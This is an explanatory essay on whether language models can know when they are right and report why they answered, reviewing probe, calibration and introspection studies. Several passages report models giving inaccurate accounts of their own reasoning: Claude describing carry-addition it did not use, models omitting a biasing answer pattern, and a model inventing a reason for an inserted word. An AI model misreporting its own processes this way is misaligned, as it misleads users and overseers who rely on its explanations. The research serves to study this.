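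The choice of questions probably matters too. A probe can do well on trivia by telling widely known facts from obscure ones, a difference that mostly disappears if all the questions are obscure. But GPT-4o's probabilities did well on questions from the same source, so the result probably also depends on the model. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to give one model the same questions in both formats and, for each format, train a probe for correctness at the end of the question.

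### Confidence before and after solving

The feeling of knowing comes before an answer, but people can also judge an answer once they have it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measured both kinds of confidence in models by asking each model how likely it was to solve a problem, having it solve the problem, and then asking how likely its solution was to be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.20 means a gap of 20 percentage points. The results for two models released in 2026 were as follows.

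| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

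The way Kale chose the problems may have inflated these large calibration errors. He selected samples in which neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 per cent. A model that is 95 per cent confident of every answer and right 95 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it will seem overconfident by 30 points on a sample chosen so that only 65 per cent of its answers are right. The figures for maths and logic may therefore be a poor guide to how well calibrated these models are in ordinary use. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones however many there are of each.

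Solving the problem first made little difference to AUROC for facts but a large difference for Claude in maths. Before Claude solved a maths problem, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. That fits the failure of the trivia direction on word problems, because it is often impossible to tell whether a calculation will go wrong before doing it. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, since its AUROC in maths was already 0.72 before it started solving.

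Kale's "after" figures come from models that had just written out a solution and could read it over, so his comparison isn't quite between answers with and without reasoning. An immediate answer falls between his two stages, because the model has an answer to judge but no working. Kumaran and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which prompting models to think step by step improved the calibration of their stated confidence, even for models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length.

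Kale also trained probes on five smaller open models. Before the models answered, the best probe predicted their success better than their stated confidence did, with an AUROC 0.11 higher for factual questions and 0.05 higher for maths. The models' states therefore contained information about success that their stated confidence didn't convey. The probes also had much lower calibration error for facts and logic, but that comparison is less fair because Kale had fitted the probes to samples with the same mix of right and wrong answers, and hadn't adjusted the models' stated confidence in this way.

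### Difficulty

A probe may predict whether a model's answer is right by detecting only how hard the question is. Similarly, a teacher who predicts that pupils will fail the hardest questions will often be right without knowing anything about the pupils.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. After the model had written only four tokens of reasoning, a probe on its internal state predicted whether its final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. The mix of easy and hard problems could account for much of the gap between this score and the near-chance results on word problems. The model solved 85 per cent of the easy problems and 32 per cent of the hard ones, so a classifier given only whether each problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

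David measured the probe's AUROC separately for each group and found 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. So the probe did more than tell the two groups apart, although problems within each group also vary in difficulty. He stopped every solution at 512 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted which solutions would fit within that limit.

The best way to rule out question difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and applied a probe to the model's state over the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

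Across different questions, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But on a second, harder set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.68, and those probabilities did equally well when combined with simple facts about each question, such as how many steps its proof needed. Adding the probe to these predictors raised the AUROC to 0.73, but the uncertainty range for this gain included zero.

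Kirin then tested the probe on 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of pairs, so it wasn't only detecting how difficult the question was. It may have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion, though. The wrong answer reached its conclusion first in most pairs, and the probe's success came almost entirely from these. In the others it was right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A simple program that read the same 48 tokens of text did just as well as the probe, so the information was also available in the text.

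These experiments concern models that have started to reason. Kirin's comparison is impossible when a model answers immediately, because the model's state after reading a question is identical each time, so a probe that reads only the question gives every answer to it the same score. The probe can detect only how difficult the question is for this model, which isn't the same as how difficult it is in general. Researchers could separate the two by testing two models on questions that only one of them gets right. If each model's probe gives higher scores to the questions its own model gets right, the probes must be detecting more than general difficulty.

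### Familiar names

Javier Ferrando and colleagues found features in small models that distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that some of these features respond mainly to familiar names and others mainly to unfamiliar ones. Steering a chat model with these features made it either invent facts about unknown people or refuse to answer questions about familiar ones.

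This is close to what Reder and Ritter found in people. Familiarity with a name is a useful sign that one knows something about the person, but it doesn't guarantee that one knows the answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They traced the error to features for familiar names, which suppress the model's usual tendency to say that it can't answer.

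Some of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results also suggest that the probe detects familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. The question about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored among the highest, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The question about Jim Carter, a less famous actor, scored among the lowest, and the model answered it correctly. These are extreme cases from thousands of questions, and any imperfect probe will produce some like them, but they are the mistakes one would expect from a probe that detected fame.

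When models replied "I don't know", their scores were usually even lower than for wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction also represents confidence. The low scores are equally consistent with the direction representing familiarity, because a model may say it doesn't know when it fails to recognise a name.

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain everything, because the trivia direction still had an AUROC of about 0.8 on simple sums, where all the numbers are fairly familiar. But larger numbers may be both less familiar and harder to add. To test whether a probe detects more than familiarity, researchers could ask several questions about one famous person, some of which the model can answer and some of which it can't. A probe that detects only the name should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

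### Truth and common opinion

A similar objection applies to probes that read complete statements. Marks and Tegmark showed that their truth directions didn't simply separate probable text from improbable text. But they used simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledged that they therefore couldn't tell truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann directly challenged truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They found that two published methods that had seemed to work well did badly on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe for truth should handle these, since adding "not" to a true statement makes it false. They also argued that even a successful probe might have found some other property that usually goes with truth. They left open the possibility that models have beliefs,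 because keeping track of what is true could well help a model predict text.

Negation is a fair test, but a probe might fail it just because its training examples contained no negations. Marks and Tegmark got better results when they trained probes on statements together with their negations. But even a probe that handles negation perfectly could be detecting common opinion rather than truth, since anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also disbelieves the negation.

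The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted are more informative because many were false, yet truth probes often couldn't tell them from facts the model had learnt normally. So the probes weren't detecting whether a claim was true. They may have been detecting whether the model accepted it or how often its training text had asserted it, but the two coincided here.

If every document a model has read contains the same mistake, no internal state could do much better at recording how likely the model is to be right. A fairer test would use a mistake that most documents contain but that the better sources correct.

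### Popular errors and obscure facts

When a model is asked "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", it will be right, but the name is also familiar, the question is easy, and nearly everyone agrees on the answer. A high score from a probe could reflect any of these. The same is true of most trivia, because people tend to write more about well-known things and to get them right.

Popular errors and obscure facts separate these explanations. Many people think that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, is slightly less than 1, but the two are equal. Hardly anyone outside England has an opinion about which country Hungerford is in, but a model may well know. Suppose a model makes the popular mistake about 0.999… and gets Hungerford right. A question-only probe should then give these scores, depending on what it detects:

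| What the probe detects | 0.999…, answered wrongly | Hungerford, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will be right | Low | High |
| How familiar the subject is | High | Low |
| How widely people agree on the model's answer | High | Low |
| How hard the question is for most people | Low | Low |

Researchers can draw popular errors from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2021. The larger models of the time generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at reproducing what people write. Current models' training data probably includes corrections of most of these errors, so researchers would need to keep only the errors that a particular model still makes.

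Researchers would also need many questions of each kind, because a single question could have an unusual score for other reasons. To separate familiarity from common opinion, they could add questions about familiar subjects on which people disagree, such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

None of the experiments described here ran this full comparison, and their results support different explanations. The wording of trivia questions predicts success about as well as the internal state does, which suggests that the state reflects how difficult the question is. Milne and the features for familiar names suggest that it reflects familiarity, and the implanted facts suggest that truth probes track what the training text asserts. At most, these results show that a model's state often contains information that correlates with being right, and that this information is less reliable when the usual signs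 of being right are misleading.

"Is Fermat's Last Theorem false?" is like the question about *Hamlet*. The theorem is famous and mathematicians agree that it is true, so almost any model will answer correctly, and every explanation in the table predicts a high score. A better test, based on Euler's conjecture, would be to ask whether four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can add up to another fifth power. The right answer is "Yes", as Lander and Parkin's counterexample shows, but far fewer people have written about it, and the question looks so much like Fermat's that a model could easily answer "No". If a probe gave high scores to models that answered "Yes" and low scores to models that answered "No", the familiarity of the subject would be an unlikely explanation.

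## Whether a model can tell why it gave an answer

If someone asks David why he thinks Fermat's Last Theorem is true, he can say that Wiles proved it and that he hasn't followed the proof himself. A model that answered "No" when asked whether the theorem is false may give much the same explanation. That explanation is probably true, because the model almost certainly didn't evaluate the theorem. But nearly everyone who accepts the theorem does so on authority, so a model could give this explanation by repeating what people usually say, without any information about how it produced its answer.

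People can report what they were thinking about, and they can also report their grounds for a claim, meaning the evidence, proof or source on which they accept it. Suppose Carla rejects 1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹² and says she was thinking about odd and even numbers. That may be true, but she could still be wrong to say that this is why she rejected the equation. She may have remembered Fermat's Last Theorem first and noticed the parity argument afterward.

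To compare the model with David, we need to know whether it can report its grounds for an answer. Most experiments have tested only whether models can report the content of their internal states. For example, Sonnet 4.5 named rugby instead of soccer after researchers swapped the two in its J-space.

### How well people know their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases explain their choice using general ideas about why anyone would make it, which an onlooker could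 apply just as well.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this evidence compares individual reports with an effect measured across a group, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had made no difference. So some of the people who chose it were probably wrong about their reasons, but we can't tell which ones.

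Language models make a similar mistake. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

David's report seems more reliable than the shoppers', because he is naming a source he remembers, not explaining a subtle influence. But people also forget sources. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas with and without AI, and later had to say which were which. Of the ideas they correctly recognised, they remembered the source without guessing for an estimated 39 per cent. The figure was 62 per cent for the longer texts they had written about the ideas.

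Even if Anna has forgotten that she heard about Fermat's theorem on television, she can still say that somebody must have told her, because she knows she could never have proved it. She would be right, but anyone who knew how little mathematics she had studied could have said the same.

A model could make the same inference, since its training text describes how language models work. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well, which is a reason to suspect that models often make something like this inference.

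### What counts as introspection

Under an undemanding definition that Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025, a model introspects when it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process links that state to the description. Their example is a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. If the model has just written a wild sentence, it may conclude that its temperature is high. The temperature caused the wild wording, which caused the report, so they count this as a minimal case of introspection.

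Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asks for more. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
- **Causal grounding.** The description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that says "I recalled it" however it got the answer doesn't meet this criterion.
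- **Internality.** The state must not influence the description only through what the model has already written. This excludes the model that works out its temperature by reading its own sentence.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just put the state into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" while it is writing "I am thinking about", it may finish with "love" only because that word has become likely.

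Adopting internality makes little difference for an immediate answer, because nobody can tell from the word "No" how a model produced it. But the question may indicate how. For example, anyone who reads "Is Fermat's Last Theorem false?" can guess that a model will answer from memory. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore require privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on something in its internal state that the input doesn't reveal.

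They also agree with Lindsey that this isn't enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the model's internal state, but the program would only be detecting that a threshold had been crossed, as a smoke alarm does.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could notice a concept added to their residual stream. He made the vector for each concept from "Tell me about" prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues did. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported noticing it before writing the word.

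At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they weren't just creating a general bias towards "yes".

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm. The concept affected what the model wrote, but the model didn't report the injection. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that researchers could inject thoughts, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

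How much a model reports can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped and asked about the injection in the next exchange. The wording of the first exchange was fixed, so the model could detect the injection only from the internal vectors that attention had stored for those earlier tokens.

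At first, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one, so the document hadn't just made "yes" more likely in general.

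It is less clear that the explanation helped because the model understood it. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether any concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked best. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Injections also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to questions that confused it, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

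The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent in Qwen's later layers, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its internal state contains nothing to report. The same may be true when a model says it doesn't know how it got an answer.

### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

In Lindsey's experiment, a model that detected only that something was odd would be right on the same trials as one that detected tampering with its internal state. Singh and colleagues tested for the difference by adding trials in which they left the internal state alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's results, often classified these trials as internal tampering too. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation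 apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer.

This is a good objection to saying that the models knew someone had altered their activations. It doesn't show that they had no access to their internal states, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. Someone who says she feels dizzy is reporting how she feels, even if she doesn't know whether an illness or a fairground ride caused it.

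Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published in September 2026, gave models a task that requires more than noticing that something is odd. They listed ten words in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected position or say "none" as its very first token. This table shows the average results over six ways of labelling the positions, in per cent:

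| Model | Named the right position | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 88 |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10 per cent of the time. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size instead of concepts, the models did worse than that, so they weren't just detecting any large disturbance. But the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the scores for concepts are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary concept.

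They also found that separate parts of the network determine whether the model reports an injection and which position it names. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work independently. In the middle layers, 32 heads, which the researchers call gate heads, influenced whether the model named any position. One or two later heads, called router heads, influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model often said "none" even though the router heads still carried information about the position.

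Gate heads help explain how a model can have information about its own state without reporting it. But naming a position doesn't require a model to know why it accepts a claim, so even a model with perfect scores wouldn't necessarily be in David's situation.

### Disowning an answer

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote Claude's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude's usual answer was that the word was an accident.

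A model could do this by reading the sentence again and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply. To find out whether it also used its earlier state, Lindsey repeated the test with the concept "bread" injected while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. So the model's judgement of whether it had meant the word depended partly on its state before the word appeared.

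This shows that a later report can depend on the model's state before it answered, as a report of its reasons for the answer would have to. But when Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. It was using information about whether it had been about to say the word, but it apparently had no information about why.

### Knowing oneself and resembling oneself

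In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues, including Owain Evans, tested whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. According to Lindsey's summary, these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that others lack.

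However, the models had no such advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers. This result matters most for judging models' reports of their reasons, because a model that can't tell whether a hint would change its answer probably can't be relied on to say afterwards that the hint was its reason.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they give to the sentences themselves. A model that can consult its own knowledge should predict its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. According to Lindsey, the paper found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, but found no further advantage when a model predicts itself.

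Someone may be good at predicting what her identical twin will order in a restaurant without access to her twin's thoughts. She could use the same method to predict her own order. So when a model describes itself correctly, we have to ask whether a similar model would have given the same description of it.

Grammar is a narrow subject, and a model that fails to report on it might still be able to report how it answered a question about Fermat. But the comparison with a similar model would be just as useful there. If another model, shown only the question and the "No", is equally good at recognizing that the first model relied on authority, we learn nothing extra from the first model's own report.

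### How Claude says it adds

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. One process estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit from 6 + 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it.

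The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. Training adjusted the network to get sums right and to write explanations like the ones people write, but nothing required the network's explanation to match the method it used.

For the comparison with David, though, Claude only needs to be able to tell calculating from recalling, and it was right that it had calculated 36 + 59. Researchers could test whether that part of its report was causally grounded by asking how it got the answer to a sum it had memorised. If it again said that it had added the units and carried the 1, it would have been right about calculating 36 + 59 only by luck.

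An explanation can also be perceptive without helping the model that gives it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to pick out the answer written by a teenager, then explain their choices after learning who wrote it. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, referring to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet it was also the least accurate and the most confident when each model judged independently without being told who had written what.

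*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that if a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, the forward passes that produced the explanation may not have used that information, or they may have used it without it appearing in the text. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state, rather than read more explanations, to find out how they come about.

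### Training models to report on themselves

Training models on correct reports can fail to fix this. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues trained small models to report the activity of a single unit in their own network at a particular word. The reports correlated well with the real values, but when the researchers replaced a value with a different one, the reports often didn't change, especially for units in later layers.

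Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. The model had learnt to predict the unit's activity from other information that usually goes with it, much as someone might guess the outdoor temperature from the date instead of a thermometer. Those guesses would correlate with the temperature over a year, but they would be wrong during a January heatwave.

A model trained to output "I recalled it" for famous theorems and "I worked it out" for sums could make the same mistake. Its reports would usually be right, but they could be based on the kind of question rather than on how the model produced the answer.

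Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also replacing values at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. This made the reports depend much more on the unit itself and improved them on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the clues the model had been using were less reliable. The improvement didn't extend to units or layers left out of the training.

Sometimes a model learns to report the reasons for its choices without any training on such reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character gave fixed weights to five attributes. For example, with just two attributes, Samsa might give quietness a weight of 3 and cheapness a weight of 1. A machine that scores 0.8 for quietness and 0.2 for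 cheapness gets 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6. Another that scores 0.4 and 1 gets 2.2, so Samsa prefers the first. The training data included only the characters' choices, not their weights.

Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model what weights each character used, and compared its replies with the weights that best explained its choices. Partway through training, the weights behind the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The characters' weights were random, so the model couldn't have inferred them from what people usually want in a washing machine.

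The researchers also tested whether the reports and the choices had a common cause inside the model. They trained 32 pairs of small additions to the network, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each addition, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They compared the two patterns of contributions using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

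This is the best evidence here that a model can report reasons and not just topics. But the weights are a general policy, so a model that correctly says that Samsa cares about quietness hasn't shown that it can say why it chose a machine on a particular occasion. It might have picked that machine because it was listed first, much as the shoppers chose stockings by their position. Smaller models in the same family learnt to choose well, but didn't learn to report the weights through ordinary training.

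### Where an answer came from

A model given a document and a question can answer from the document or from what it learnt in training. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters which of the two they had used. When the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the models answered "Tokyo" and said the answer came from the document. When the document was about Canada, they answered "Paris" and said they had used their own knowledge.

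The models could have worked this out by reading the document again. To check, Afendulev and colleagues replaced the document after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. The models could quote the new document, but their reports of the source never changed.

Next, the researchers took two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris". In one, the document said that Paris was the capital, and the model reported using the document. In the other, the document was irrelevant, and the model reported using its own knowledge. The researchers then copied the vectors that attention stored for the question and answer from one run into the other. The text of the receiving run stayed the same, but its report changed to match the other run every time.

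They then tried to find which part of the stored vectors was responsible. In each layer, they averaged the value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on, and fitted a direction u, of length 1, that separated the two kinds of run. They fitted one such direction for the question and another for the answer. They copied a vector v_D from one run but kept the receiving run's own component along u, taken from its original vector v_R:

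v = v_D − (v_D·u)u + (v_R·u)u

If v_D is (3, 4), v_R is (1, 2) and u is (1, 0), the result is (1, 4). With this adjustment and a similar one to the vectors that attention uses to find information, the report changed in about 1 per cent of cases in one model and never in the other. A small part of the stored state therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect.

These reports meet two of Lindsey's criteria, because they depend causally on a state from when the model was answering, and nobody could infer that state from the words. Their accuracy is harder to judge. The answer "Tokyo" must have come from the document, but if a model already knows that Paris is the capital and also reads it in the document, it might answer from memory and still say that it used the document. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the state may record that the document contained the answer, not that the model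 used it. They also analysed only runs in which the initial report was the one they expected, so their results can't show how often such reports are right.

Some evidence suggests that the state is connected with whether the model uses the document or its memory. When the researchers steered two of the models along the same directions as they answered, 51 to 85 per cent of the answers switched from the document's answer to the one from memory, or the reverse, against the instructions in the prompt.

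Singh and colleagues' objection also applies to an earlier study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their internal states favoured their own knowledge or a conflicting claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues matched or beat those predictions with a simple classifier that saw only the names, such as "France" and "Rome". Afendulev and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the question and answer identical.

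Models also lose track of sources over a longer conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models on pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model had to think of one in others. When the researchers asked straight away who had supplied the word, the models always recognised their own. When they asked after a whole block of pairs, the models recognised their own words only 47.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the user's words 66.4 per cent of the time. People make similar mistakes with word pairs, often thinking that they read a word they had only imagined.

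### How to test for recalled, inferred and guessed answers

In Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, "knowledge" covers everything that doesn't come from the document, so a model would give the same report whether it had recalled an answer, inferred it from other facts or guessed. None of the experiments described here tests whether a model can correctly report which of these three it did, and direct tests of this seem to be rare.

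The main difficulty in testing a model's explanation of an answer is finding out how it actually got the answer. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) estimates this by moving the right option in multiple-choice questions to different positions. A model that does well only when the right option is in one position has probably memorised the question, whereas reasoning should work in any position. But a model that remembers that Paris is the capital of France will also choose Paris wherever it appears. The method also gives estimates across many questions, but testing a model's explanations requires knowing how it got each answer.

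It would be better to control what the model learns, as Balesni and colleagues did with their invented people. Researchers could invent several hundred people and ask who created each one's favourite programming language, giving the model two names to choose from. They would divide the people into three groups at random:

- For the first group, training would state the answer directly, for example that Martin Odersky created Lena's favourite language, without naming the language.
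- For the second, training would say only that the person's favourite language is Scala. The model would have to combine this with what it already knows about who created Scala.
- For the third, training would say nothing about the person's favourite language, so the model would have to guess.

The researchers would keep only the right answers and ask the model whether it had recalled, inferred or guessed each one. Since the questions all look alike and the names are invented, the model couldn't tell from the wording which group a question belonged to.

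They would also have to check that the model used the intended route. Ablating the model's representation of Scala while it answers should spoil many answers in the second group but few in the first. The experiment would need a model that can often make this inference without writing anything. Llama 3 8B usually failed, but newer models are much better at it.

Even an accurate report could come from the model checking again what it knows after it has answered. When asked about Lena, the model might try to recall her favourite language, find nothing, and conclude that it must have recalled the creator directly. To rule this out, researchers could use Afendulev and colleagues' method of changing the stored state after the answer and before the question about grounds. They could make that state more like the state after an inferred answer. If the report then changes from "recalled" to "inferred",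 it depends on how the model answered.

If nine-tenths of the answers were recalled, a model that always said "recalled" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each of the three groups and average the results, which would give that model 33 per cent. They should also test whether another model, shown the same questions and answers, can name the groups equally well.

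It is harder for a model to say where it learnt something, because training may not leave any record of the source. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, the model had learnt more from the reliable source, but a probe couldn't identify from the model's internal state which source had defined an alias. If that information isn't there, the model can only guess at the source, and the accurate reply would be that it doesn't know.
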